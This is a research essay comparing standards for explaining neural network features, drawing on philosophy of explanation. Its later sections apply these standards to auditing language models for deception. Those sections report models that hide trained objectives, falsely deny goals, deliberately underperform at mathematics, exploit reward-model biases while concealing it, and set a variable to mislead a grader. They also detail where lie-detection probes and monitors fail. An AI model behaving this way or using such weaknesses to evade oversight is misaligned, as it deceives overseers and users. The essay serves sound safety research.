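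In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of his history of the subject, Wesley Salmon separates two claims within this thesis. The first is that every prediction is a potential explanation, in which case a high score on new texts would show that a description explains. The second is that every explanation is a potential prediction, in which case a low score would show that the description does not explain. Critics found counterexamples to both claims.

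### Barometers, flagpoles and figs

Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever a working barometer drops sharply. The law and the drop together imply that a storm is coming, so the argument meets all four conditions. But the drop doesn't explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. As Salmon points out, people do not accept one effect of a common cause as the explanation of another.

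Distinguishing examples, like predicting activations, can succeed without explaining anything. If there are 20 storms in a year, and a barometer drops before each of them and at no other time, it separates stormy days from calm ones with a precision and recall of 1. Adding hard negatives, such as cloudy and humid days without a storm, doesn't change these scores. The error of treating the barometer's drop as an explanation of the storms would show up only on a day when the reading didn't match the weather, for example because someone had tampered with the instrument.

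Suppose a feature responds to capital letters, in a corpus where legal terms always appear in capitals and nothing else does. The explanation "fires on legal terms" then predicts every activation and separates every active text from every inactive one, although the legal meaning does nothing to activate the feature. The conventions for drafting contracts produce both the terms and the capitals, much as the atmosphere produces both the barometer reading and the storm. If someone retyped a contract in lowercase, the feature would not activate.

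A common cause can also link a feature to the model's behavior. Suppose an early layer detects dangerous requests, and this detection separately activates a feature and makes the model refuse. The feature predicts refusals perfectly and distinguishes them from other answers, but it does not help cause them.

The flagpole, which Salmon credits to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, concerns the direction of an explanation. If a pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

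s = h / tan θ

With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-meter pole casts a 10-meter shadow. The height of the pole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the shadow. We can also calculate the height from the shadow and the angle, as h = s × tan θ, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

Paulo and colleagues' "reputation" feature, which tends to fire where a word about reputation is likely to come next, could lead to the same mistake. Someone might describe it as firing just before such words, and a scorer that sees the complete text could use this description to find where the feature fires. But this kind of language model computes its activations from the words so far, so the next word can't have made the feature fire. If the model is writing the text, the feature helps to produce the word, and citing the word to explain the feature is like citing the shadow to explain the pole. If a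 person wrote the text, the case is more like the barometer, because the earlier words both led the person to the next word and activated the feature.

Salmon also doubts that every prediction needs a law. If he has tried many figs from one tree and found them all tasteless, he can warn a friend about the next one without knowing any law about figs. Intruder tests, which involve no description, rely on the same ability to generalize from examples.

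### Paresis and the unlucky ticket holder

Michael Scriven's counterexample is a case where we seem able to explain an outcome we couldn't have predicted. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that occurs only in people whose earlier stages went untreated. If a patient develops it, untreated syphilis seems to be the explanation. But only about 25% of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they won't.

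The invented "stop" feature from the earlier comparison has the same structure. Of a million texts, 1,000 contain the word "stop", and the feature fires on 100 of those and on no others. Someone who knows only that a text contains "stop" should predict that the feature will stay inactive. But when the feature does fire, the word is clearly part of the reason.

Hempel replied that a necessary condition for an event does not generally explain it. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won. Salmon adds that the paresis case refutes only a version of the thesis broad enough to cover statistical explanations. In a deductive explanation, the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who knew the premises in advance could have predicted it.

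The text and the network's weights together determine the activation, which limits what the paresis case can show about neural networks. A complete description of what separates the 100 active texts from the other 900 would make prediction possible. So the case doesn't show that a full explanation of a feature could fail to predict. It does suggest that an incomplete explanation can be worth having even if it predicts badly, and a theory of explanation ought to account for that.

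In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argues that a why-question has a contrast class, a set of alternatives to the thing in question, which people usually leave unstated. Untreated syphilis explains why the mayor got paresis when other people in town did not, but it doesn't explain why he got it when other members of his club with untreated syphilis did not. Similarly, in the sweepstakes example, having a ticket explains why the winner won and a neighbor who never bought one did not, but it doesn't explain why the winner won and another ticket holder lost.

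In a discriminative test, the contrast set serves as van Fraassen's contrast class. "It contains *stop*" explains why the feature fired on "please don't stop" rather than on "please don't go", but not why it fired on "please don't stop" rather than on "the bus stop was empty". Seen this way, neither the broad explanation's high score with random negatives nor its low score with hard negatives is its real score, because each correctly measures how well it answers a different question.

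Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) proposes a difference condition, under which explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. If Jones has paresis and Smith does not, and only Jones had syphilis, the syphilis meets the condition even though most people with syphilis never develop paresis. The condition largely supports the discriminative standard, but it also requires the difference to be a cause. A falling barometer distinguishes stormy days from calm ones, and legal terms distinguish texts that activate the capital-letters feature from texts that do not, but neither meets the condition because neither is a cause of the outcome.

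### Relevance without causes

Salmon tried for a time to capture this kind of relevance with probabilities alone. A property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a group A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

so that learning about C changes the probability of B. His example of an irrelevant property is John Jones, a man who takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. It is true without exception that men who regularly take the pills do not become pregnant, and it follows that Jones won't. By Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions this looks like an explanation. But the probability of pregnancy is zero for men with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. For women, they change the probability.

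Precision and recall, the measures used for feature descriptions, help to locate the fault. "Takes the pills" picks out men who don't become pregnant with a precision of 1, but if ten men in a thousand take them, its recall is 0.01. A description such as "polite requests not to stop" would have the same fault if the feature also fired on rude requests. Every text that fits the description would activate the feature, but politeness would make no difference. A test can detect this only if it includes texts that activate the feature but aren't polite. If every activating text in the sample happens to be polite, precision and recall are both 1 despite the irrelevant condition.

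Under Salmon's theory, explaining an outcome means dividing the group into subgroups with different probabilities, until no further property would divide any of them again. The word "stop" is relevant to the "stop" feature because 10% of the 1,000 texts with the word activate it and none of the 999,000 without it do. But the 1,000 texts need dividing again, because the feature fires on all 100 in which "don't" or "won't" comes before "stop" and on none of the other 900. The finished division has 100 texts on which the feature always fires and 999,900 on which it never does. The explanation "the word *stop*" is therefore too broad in the exact sense that it leaves a subgroup that can be divided further. Hard negatives are the right test for it because they show whether a subgroup needs dividing again.

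The theory also allows syphilis to explain paresis. An explanation need not make the outcome probable, so it is enough that syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to about 25%. Of the philosophical theories considered here, this one is closest to the discriminative standard.

Salmon's statistical account of explanation has a weakness, which is that one can't always tell from probabilities which things are causes. Suppose A causes B and B causes C, or suppose instead that B causes both A and C. In either case all three are correlated, but once B is fixed, knowing A doesn't help predict C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two arrangements imply the same relations of statistical relevance, so in general no amount of observation without intervention can distinguish them. Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms.

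Neural networks are a somewhat easier case because their architecture rules out some causal arrangements. Within a single pass through the model, a later layer can't affect an earlier one. This excludes the flagpole mistake of using an effect to explain its cause, but an earlier layer can still activate a feature and separately produce the behavior that the feature seems to explain.

### Changing things, and naming the parts

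The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes James Woodward's interventionist theory, in which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must affect E only through C. In this theory, an explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions, which Woodward calls answering what-if-things-had-been-different questions.

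This handles the counterexamples in the same way. If Jones stopped taking the pills, he still wouldn't become pregnant. Pushing down a barometer's needle does not cause a storm, and lengthening a pole's shadow with a lamp does not make the pole taller.

*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels but can also cause headaches. A learning algorithm might use the headaches to predict whether the Parkinson's symptoms have eased. That prediction fails if the patient takes a painkiller that doesn't affect dopamine, because the headache goes away while the drug keeps working. The essay describes a current view on which causal explanation is prediction that still holds under interventions, so prediction is a good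 test of an explanation as long as someone has intervened on the system first.

What a researcher needs to change to test a feature description depends on the question. To find out why a feature fired, they can change the text, which requires only the ability to run the network. Retyping a contract in lowercase would show that "fires on legal terms" is wrong. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they inserted words typical of reasoning into other texts. For this question, a discriminative test becomes an interventionist one if each inactive text is a copy of an active one with a single property changed. Texts found in a corpus can differ in many ways at once.

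The edit has to change only the capitalization, though. Words in lowercase often split into different tokens from words in capitals, so the retyped contract would show that legal meaning isn't enough to activate the feature, but not that capitals are the cause. Establishing what the feature does to the model's output also requires a test that changes the feature itself, not just the text.

Woodward also allows causal generalizations that hold only over a limited range. Hooke's law, which relates the force in a spring to how far it is stretched, holds only until the spring deforms permanently or breaks. "Amplifying this feature produces words about reputation" may likewise be correct for moderate changes but not for large ones. A description of an effect is therefore incomplete without the range over which researchers tested it.

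The philosopher Carl Craver argues that a correct causal claim can fall short of a mechanistic explanation, which has to identify the parts of the system that produce the outcome and how they work together. A randomized trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how. Craver's best-known example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of how a nerve cell fires. He calls it a "mechanism sketch" because it includes the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane but leaves out the molecular processes that open and close them.

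By this measure, almost every feature description is a sketch at best. Suppose interventions on the text have confirmed the description "fires on *stop* after *don't*". A mechanistic account would add, for instance, that an attention head carries information about the negation from "don't" to the next token, and that certain neurons there respond only when the negation and "stop" occur together. Many other mechanisms could fit the same description. Salmon gives a similar example. Sailors knew for centuries that the tides follow the moon, and the moon is in fact a cause, but he doesn't think they had an explanation, because nobody before Newton knew how the two were connected.

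Other philosophers object that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. An extreme case of including detail is what *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the straightforward explanation, a complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input. It names all the parts and their organization and is never wrong, but it hardly helps anyone understand the network. Craver asks for relevant detail, so he need not accept such a record as ideal. But the example shows that causal completeness can't be the only thing that makes an explanation good.

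Mechanisms are also hard to find. *Trading places* cites results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With twenty neurons, there are about a million groups one could silence. Craver's demand is reasonable for a few important features, but if every label in a catalogue had to meet it, no labels would qualify.

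### Why explanations still need predictions

The counterexamples show that successful prediction isn't the same as explanation, but not that explanations can do without it. In *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober defend the special value of predicting new data over fitting old data. A theorist who already has the data can overfit them by building chance details into the theory. Such a theory does well on the old data but badly on new data, so a theory's success on new data is evidence that the theorist didn't overfit.

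Explainers run the same risk. Suppose 38 of a feature's 40 excerpts contain "don't stop", and the other two happen to mention German rivers. The explanation "*stop* after *don't*, and German rivers" covers all 40. If the rivers are a coincidence, including them will cause false alarms on new texts. Hitchcock and Sober add that success on new data may provide no further support if one can see that the theorist balanced fit against simplicity properly. But it is hard to check how a language model weighed its 40 excerpts, so success on new texts does provide further support for its explanation.

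This argument supports testing on new data, which simulation and detection both do, rather than predicting numbers in particular. Predicting numbers gives a description more chances to fail, but many of the predictions within a text depend on one another, and a few well-chosen hard negatives may expose more flaws than hundreds of easily predicted zeros.

Heather Douglas argues in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) that when philosophers abandoned the idea that explanation and prediction share one structure, they stopped paying attention to prediction and their theories of explanation suffered. She doesn't want to revive that idea, but she thinks of explanations as tools for thinking that help people make new predictions, and those predictions provide a check on the explanations. A plausible story that leads to no new predictions doesn't get this check.

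Douglas's view fits the evidence on feature descriptions well. Lee and colleagues' comparison suggested that an explanation can satisfy its readers and still be of little help in predicting a neuron's activations. On Douglas's view, a good explanation should also help with predictions about edited texts and altered features, so the test should include them. The interventionist standard is therefore compatible with judging explanations by prediction, but it requires harder predictions.

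### Adding up the virtues

If no single test amounts to explaining, one might use several. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a framework of this kind for research on neural networks. They start from a dispute in which two teams explained what seemed to be the same model on the same task by mechanisms that contradict each other, and researchers had no agreed way to choose. Their framework collects properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which they call explanatory virtues, from several traditions in philosophy, including Hempel and Oppenheim's. Three of them concern prediction:

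Accuracy(E) = P(x_T | E)

Precision(E) = the expected value of log P(x | E), if E is true

Fruitfulness(E) = P(x_I | E)

Here E is the explanation, x_T the data available when someone devised it, x_I the data that came later, and x any data that might turn up. Accuracy is how probable the explanation makes the known data, and fruitfulness is the same for new data. Precision is how firmly the explanation commits itself, whether or not it is right. (This isn't the precision used in earlier sections, which concerned false alarms.)

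Suppose one explanation gives a feature a 90% chance of firing on any text with "don't stop", and another gives it 50%. Using natural logarithms, their precision per text is −0.33 and −0.69, so the first is more precise. If the feature fires on nine of ten such texts, the first explanation makes the results about 40 times more probable than the second does. If it fires on only five, the first makes them about 165 times less probable. A precise explanation therefore makes the results more probable than a vague one does when it is right, and less probable when it is wrong.

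None of the three formulas accounts for causes. If legal terms and capital letters always appear together in the data, "fires on legal terms" scores as well as "fires on capital letters". Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude such cases by requiring an explanation to be valid before anyone compares its virtues. Among other things, a valid explanation traces a continuous causal chain and doesn't rest on correlations. Their rubric for fruitfulness also gives the highest rating to tests on adversarially chosen data, which could include a contract in lowercase.

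Applied strictly, the requirement would disqualify nearly all feature descriptions, because a description of when a feature fires is not a causal chain. In practice, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give SAE explanations a middle rating for causal content, reasoning that an account of one part can contribute to a full causal explanation. This leniency is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that a valid explanation must meet every condition.

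Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is that an explanation should be hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes when Demeter misses her daughter predicts one winter a year, but so would the same story with different gods. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be exchanged so easily. Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log Accuracy(E) − k(E)

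where k measures its complexity. This catches irrelevant conditions even when the test data do not. If all the active texts happen to be polite, deleting "polite" from the description leaves its accuracy unchanged and makes it simpler, so the longer description fails. A clause in an NLA's text that contributes nothing to the reconstruction, as in Šekrst and Geld's argument, would fail for a similar reason. But exchanging "legal terms" for "capital letters" changes neither accuracy nor, to any important extent, complexity. The formula can't choose between them.

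Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the virtues can conflict, most obviously when a more accurate explanation is also more complicated. They suggest looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, those that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. This eliminates explanations that are worse all round but doesn't rank the rest. The formula for being hard to vary does specify how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, but the answer depends on how one measures complexity, and they describe finding the right measure as an open problem. They name simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, without giving them weights, and let researchers with different goals make different trade-offs.

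This can't settle the dispute between the predictive and discriminative standards, because the same dispute arises within a single virtue, accuracy. In the earlier example, the feature fires with strength 10 on 50 texts containing "don't stop" and with strength 1 on 50 containing "won't stop". If the data record only whether the feature fired, the complete explanation, which covers both phrases, is right about all 100 texts. The narrow one, which covers only "don't stop", is wrong about 50, so the complete explanation is more accurate.

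If the data are the strengths themselves, the complete explanation does best by predicting 5.5 each time, for a total squared error of 2,025. The narrow explanation predicts 10 and 0, for a total of 50. If errors are normally distributed with the same spread for both explanations, the narrow one now makes the data far more probable. Accuracy therefore favors whichever standard was used to decide what data to record. Neither the formula P(x_T | E) nor a longer list of virtues can determine what x_T should contain, because that depends on what someone needs to know about the feature.

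## Which standard serves an audit for deception

An auditor checking a language model for deception must find problems that nobody has described yet, such as a goal the model picked up by accident in training. The auditor must then tell real cases from innocent ones that look the same. A false statement can be an attempt to mislead the user, a mistake, a line in a story or part of a role that the user assigned. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome.

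### Rare cases and missing contrasts

Rare events barely affect an average prediction error. Suppose one activation in 10,000 carries information about a hidden motive, and this information makes up 5% of that activation's variance. If an NLA never mentioned hidden motives, its FVE would fall by about 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, for example from 0.70 to 0.699995. Simulation has a similar weakness if a feature fires on many things and only occasionally on deception, because the few excerpts in the test probably won't include a deceptive one.

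In a discriminative test, the tester can include as many deceptive examples as they can find, so the rarity of deception matters less. The weakness is the choice of honest examples. If they are all encyclopedia entries, a classifier that responds to any kind of fiction can get a perfect score. The hard negatives for this task are honest mistakes, role-play and stories about liars.

Even a detector that separates the two groups well may make a poor alarm. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive transcripts, wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive. A million transcripts then include 100 deceptive ones, of which it catches 95. It also flags 9,999 honest ones. The share of flags that are real is

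95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

or about one in a hundred. The detector's balanced accuracy of 0.97 gives no hint of this. Catching every deceptive transcript would raise the share only to 0.99%. For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one honest transcript in 10,500. The same detector would be much more useful on a set of transcripts that other evidence had already made suspicious. If one in ten of those were deceptive, 91% of the flags would be real.

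### Probes trained on instructed lies

Researchers have reported rates close to these. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, which classifies activations by a weighted sum of their entries, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method. Goldowsky-Dill's team gave a model the same factual statement twice as its own response, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They trained the probe to identify, from the activations, which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each response so that the probe couldn't just classify the statement as true or false.

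In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging a response. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about one flag in 138 would be correct.

The training set carefully uses the same words in both conditions, but every deceptive example in it is also a role-play. Natarajan and colleagues report that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play as deceptive. When they applied the method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten collections of deceptive and honest responses, the average AUROC was 0.69. On one collection, in which models were under pressure to contradict facts they could otherwise state correctly, it was 0.37, which is worse than chance. The probe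 therefore tended to rate honest answers there as more deceptive than lies.

A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure raised that score to 0.70. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the training facts. Choosing the best probe for each collection gave an average of 0.80, although this is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. The best single probe for all ten collections averaged 0.72. The researchers conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for that.

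In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found an even larger gap. In one model, a probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on lies about the model itself, such as whether it was human, but 0.13 on false denials of dangerous knowledge. A probe trained on labeled examples of these denials scored 0.95 on others of the same kind. The activations therefore did distinguish false denials from honest answers, but the first probe usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive. This may be partly because false denials resemble ordinary refusals.

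A probe that succeeds on a new topic may still be detecting something other than deception. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies all followed a similar template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Testing the probe on lies in a different format would be more informative than testing it on lies about a different subject.

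An SAE feature labeled "deception" may likewise fire on texts about deception but not when a model deceives its user. Moustafa and colleagues found that probes performed about equally well on SAE features and raw activations, though they had expected that the features might isolate deception more cleanly. If one feature had fired on every kind of lie and on little else, a probe could have relied on it. This result is only indirect evidence about labels, because the probes combined many features.

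A model may have no single feature for deception. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may often play this move because its search evaluates one position after another, without any component that represents the idea. They don't think language models deceive in quite this way, but the example shows that a recognizable pattern of behavior needn't have one internal cause.

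### Which examples count as deception

All these scores assume that someone has labeled the examples correctly. Smith and colleagues argue that correct labeling is often impossible at present, because whether a response is strategic deception depends on what the model believes and intends. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only have a trained reaction, like an opossum that plays dead, whereas a poker player who bluffs would act differently if the opponent seemed to believe something else. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

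Role-play makes deception harder to label. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and tone of voice, as if writing a story. When researchers asked it who was most likely to send prompts from this test, it often named an AI safety researcher.

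A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini kept to that identity so persistently that Smith and colleagues doubt it was lying.

They consider several ways around these problems and find each useful but insufficient. Researchers could look for any statement the model believes to be false, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could take their labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but would then label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write it down. They could also train a model to hold a known belief, but would then have to check that the training worked.

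Cooney and colleagues checked this by reading the chain of thought. They trained 13 models with hidden behaviors that the models' written reasoning revealed. One reasoned that the user was female, chose feminine verb forms when translating the user's text into French, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. When a prompt induced the lies, probes and a method based on word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. They point out that verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method can already detect.

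In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better results, including on seven of the same designs. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts. In most of these, the context or common knowledge showed whether a statement was false, as when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used. They then asked models with hidden goals about those goals and about goals they didn't have. Two models can give the same denial when only one is lying, so the words alone don't reveal which denial is the lie.

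The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. These were clear cases, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had confirmed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained one of the eight models to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider but to behave normally with free users. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With free users, it caught 2%. They suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested only the free version would get no warning. If one denial in 10,000 were false, only about one flag in 210 would be correct, even at the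 rates measured with business customers.

It is also unclear how much the probes add to asking the model directly. When the researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) likewise found that asking a censored model to judge its own answer was a strong baseline, and that probes were an alternative that needs little compute. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found in simulated audits that access to the last layer's activations was important for detecting lies, but that access to more layers didn't always help with kinds of lie missing from the training set.

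Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". The newer results strengthen the case for the weak hope. The difference between business and free users is a serious problem for the strong hope, because an auditor can't test every persona a model might adopt.

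### Reading a suspicion the model doesn't state

A probe can only test for a problem that someone has already thought of, but an NLA doesn't need a question, so it can suggest problems that nobody was looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros. It used one anyway, and set a variable to state that it hadn't. Its output didn't discuss how anyone would grade the script, but the NLA texts described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader.

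The most systematic evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters to auditors because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated company plans to replace the model, and the model learns that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and in one transcript it never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the NLA texts included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

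Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should make that belief more or less likely and checked whether the NLA texts changed too. They took texts from 50 random tokens in each response and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of them.

They first compared evaluations with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They treated this 4% as the noise level and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

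They also steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a similar prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, steering toward the announcement raised the measure and steering away lowered it. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

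All three comparisons apply the discriminative standard, because they test whether the NLA texts distinguish one condition from another. They therefore do not rule out Šekrst and Geld's objection that the state may encode the format of a benchmark rather than a belief. A harder comparison would contrast real messages that look like exam questions, such as a student's homework, with tests that look like ordinary requests. The steering result is the weakest of the three against this objection, because adding a direction taken from text about testing could produce NLA texts about testing whatever the model believed.

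The measure's value on its own also means little. If each text had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test for no good reason, 50 texts per transcript would produce a false flag in about 5% of transcripts. The measure can be too low as well. In the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA measure detected it. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

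### An audit with a known answer

An audit of a deliberately altered model is easier to check, because the people who altered the model know what there is to find. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and had teams look for it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

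Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training data described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases included favoring recipes with chocolate and avoiding recommendations to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An agent won only if it discovered that the model knew its habits exploited errors in reward models, so noticing odd recipes was not enough.

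With an NLA, agents could win without access to the training data. Typically, an agent asked the altered model for something like a recipe, noticed the odd behavior, and found NLA texts that described it as a known reward model bias. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, agents with an SAE had succeeded only if the SAE's training data included the documents about the invented study. The NLA wasn't trained on these documents, but it started as a copy of the altered model, so it had access to whatever that model had learned from them.

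This is good evidence that NLAs help to find a hypothesis, but weaker evidence that they can confirm one. The researchers had changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, so an agent could win partly by reporting the NLA's texts. Those texts were right in this game, but nobody would know the answer in advance when auditing a production model.

The result also depended on the NLA's layer and on which training data the agents could search. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Agents that could search only the early training data did well without an NLA, because they quickly found the documents about the Oxford study.

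### Asking an activation oracle

Activation oracles can answer an auditor's questions about an activation, such as whether the model is hiding a secret word. Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, even on models that were trained further after the oracle was built. But auditors can only ask about problems they think of. An oracle may also infer something the model did not. For example, it may combine several clues and answer that the user is Irish, although the model had only registered the separate clues.

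A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may just guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to an observation that an NLA produces unprompted.

Tests with closer contrasts gave poor results. In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, about half of the oracle's answers on reasoning problems were vague or generic. On 20 prompts, half of which contained a hint that changed the model's answer, the oracle detected the hint's influence with an AUROC of 0.60.

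In another test, the researchers gave a model problems with or without the information needed to solve them, and took 54 phrases that occurred naturally in its answers to both. The words in each pair were the same, but the model's state was different. The oracle gave the same verdict for both phrases in 53 pairs. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, calls the underlying problem text inversion. Much of an oracle's training is predicting the words near an activation, so it can give a plausible answer by recovering those words without detecting anything else about the model's state.

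### Detecting an unusual mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires neither a description of the problem nor examples of it. It asks whether a model produced an output by its usual mechanism. Researchers record activations on examples they trust and flag new activations that differ too much from them. One measure of the difference is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

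where h is the new activation, μ is the average of the trusted ones, and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction and how those variations are related. If trusted activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in an unrelated direction, a deviation of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the narrow direction but only 0.5 in the wide one.

EleutherAI tested this on models trained to answer accurately when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable rule for names from another, such as Bob. The detector received only easy questions with Alice-type names. It then had to pick out Bob-type answers to hard questions containing names it hadn't encountered. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.87. When detectors could also examine the unlabeled test examples as a batch, the best average was 0.94. Detection had reached 0.95 on an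 earlier version with only the names Alice and Bob, but a detector could solve it by detecting which name was present.

The averages combine very different results. The Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect on most question sets, but no method worked consistently on questions about science or sentiment. In the science set, the correct answer was "true" for over 95% of the trusted examples and "false" for over 95% of the test examples, so even normal answers probably looked unusual.

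The detector may flag a new topic as readily as a deceptive answer, so an anomaly is only a reason to look more closely. It will also miss deception if the trusted examples already include some. But it has the advantage of not depending on a list of known lies. A probe trained to separate misconceptions from correct statements scored only 0.64 on the same task.

### Finding a problem and confirming it

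The predictive standard has produced the more useful tool for finding hypotheses. A classifier needs two groups of examples, which nobody can collect for a problem that no one has described. Such a problem can appear in an NLA's texts because they can be about anything. But an NLA with a high FVE can still miss rare problems, so an auditor can't rule out a problem just because it doesn't appear in the texts. Anomaly detection can help the auditor choose which transcripts to read.

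Where a hypothesis came from doesn't show whether it is true. Šekrst and Geld base this point on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. The discriminative standard suits confirmation better, provided the auditor builds the contrast set around the specific hypothesis.

An auditor could test the claim that Claude Mythos Preview set a variable to mislead a grader by comparing the NLA texts for the original script with those for scripts in which the variable is true, the model overlooked a macro by mistake, or the user asked for a dummy value. If the texts mention misleading a grader just as often in these innocent cases, they are no evidence of deception. If they mention it only in the original case, they reflect a real difference, but the auditor would still have to intervene on the activation to find out whether that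 difference caused the model to set the variable.

Checking flags with a second test also helps when deception is rare. The detector in the earlier example flagged 95 deceptive transcripts and 9,999 honest ones. If a second test with the same error rates examines only those transcripts, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 90 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts remain flagged, so almost half the remaining flags are correct. But if both tests wrongly flag stories about liars, the second will keep most of the first one's false alarms. The second test's contrast set should therefore include the kinds of honest transcript that the first detector wrongly flagged.

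## Which standard serves editing a model's behaviour

An auditor who has confirmed a problem will usually want someone to fix it. One way, short of retraining the model, is steering, in which an engineer adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction (for an SAE feature, its column of W₂), and α sets the strength. To choose v, an engineer might search a catalogue of feature descriptions for the concept they want to strengthen or suppress. Most of these descriptions are based on texts that activate the feature, so they may not show whether the feature influences the output or what side effects changing it would have.

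### Firing on a word and producing it

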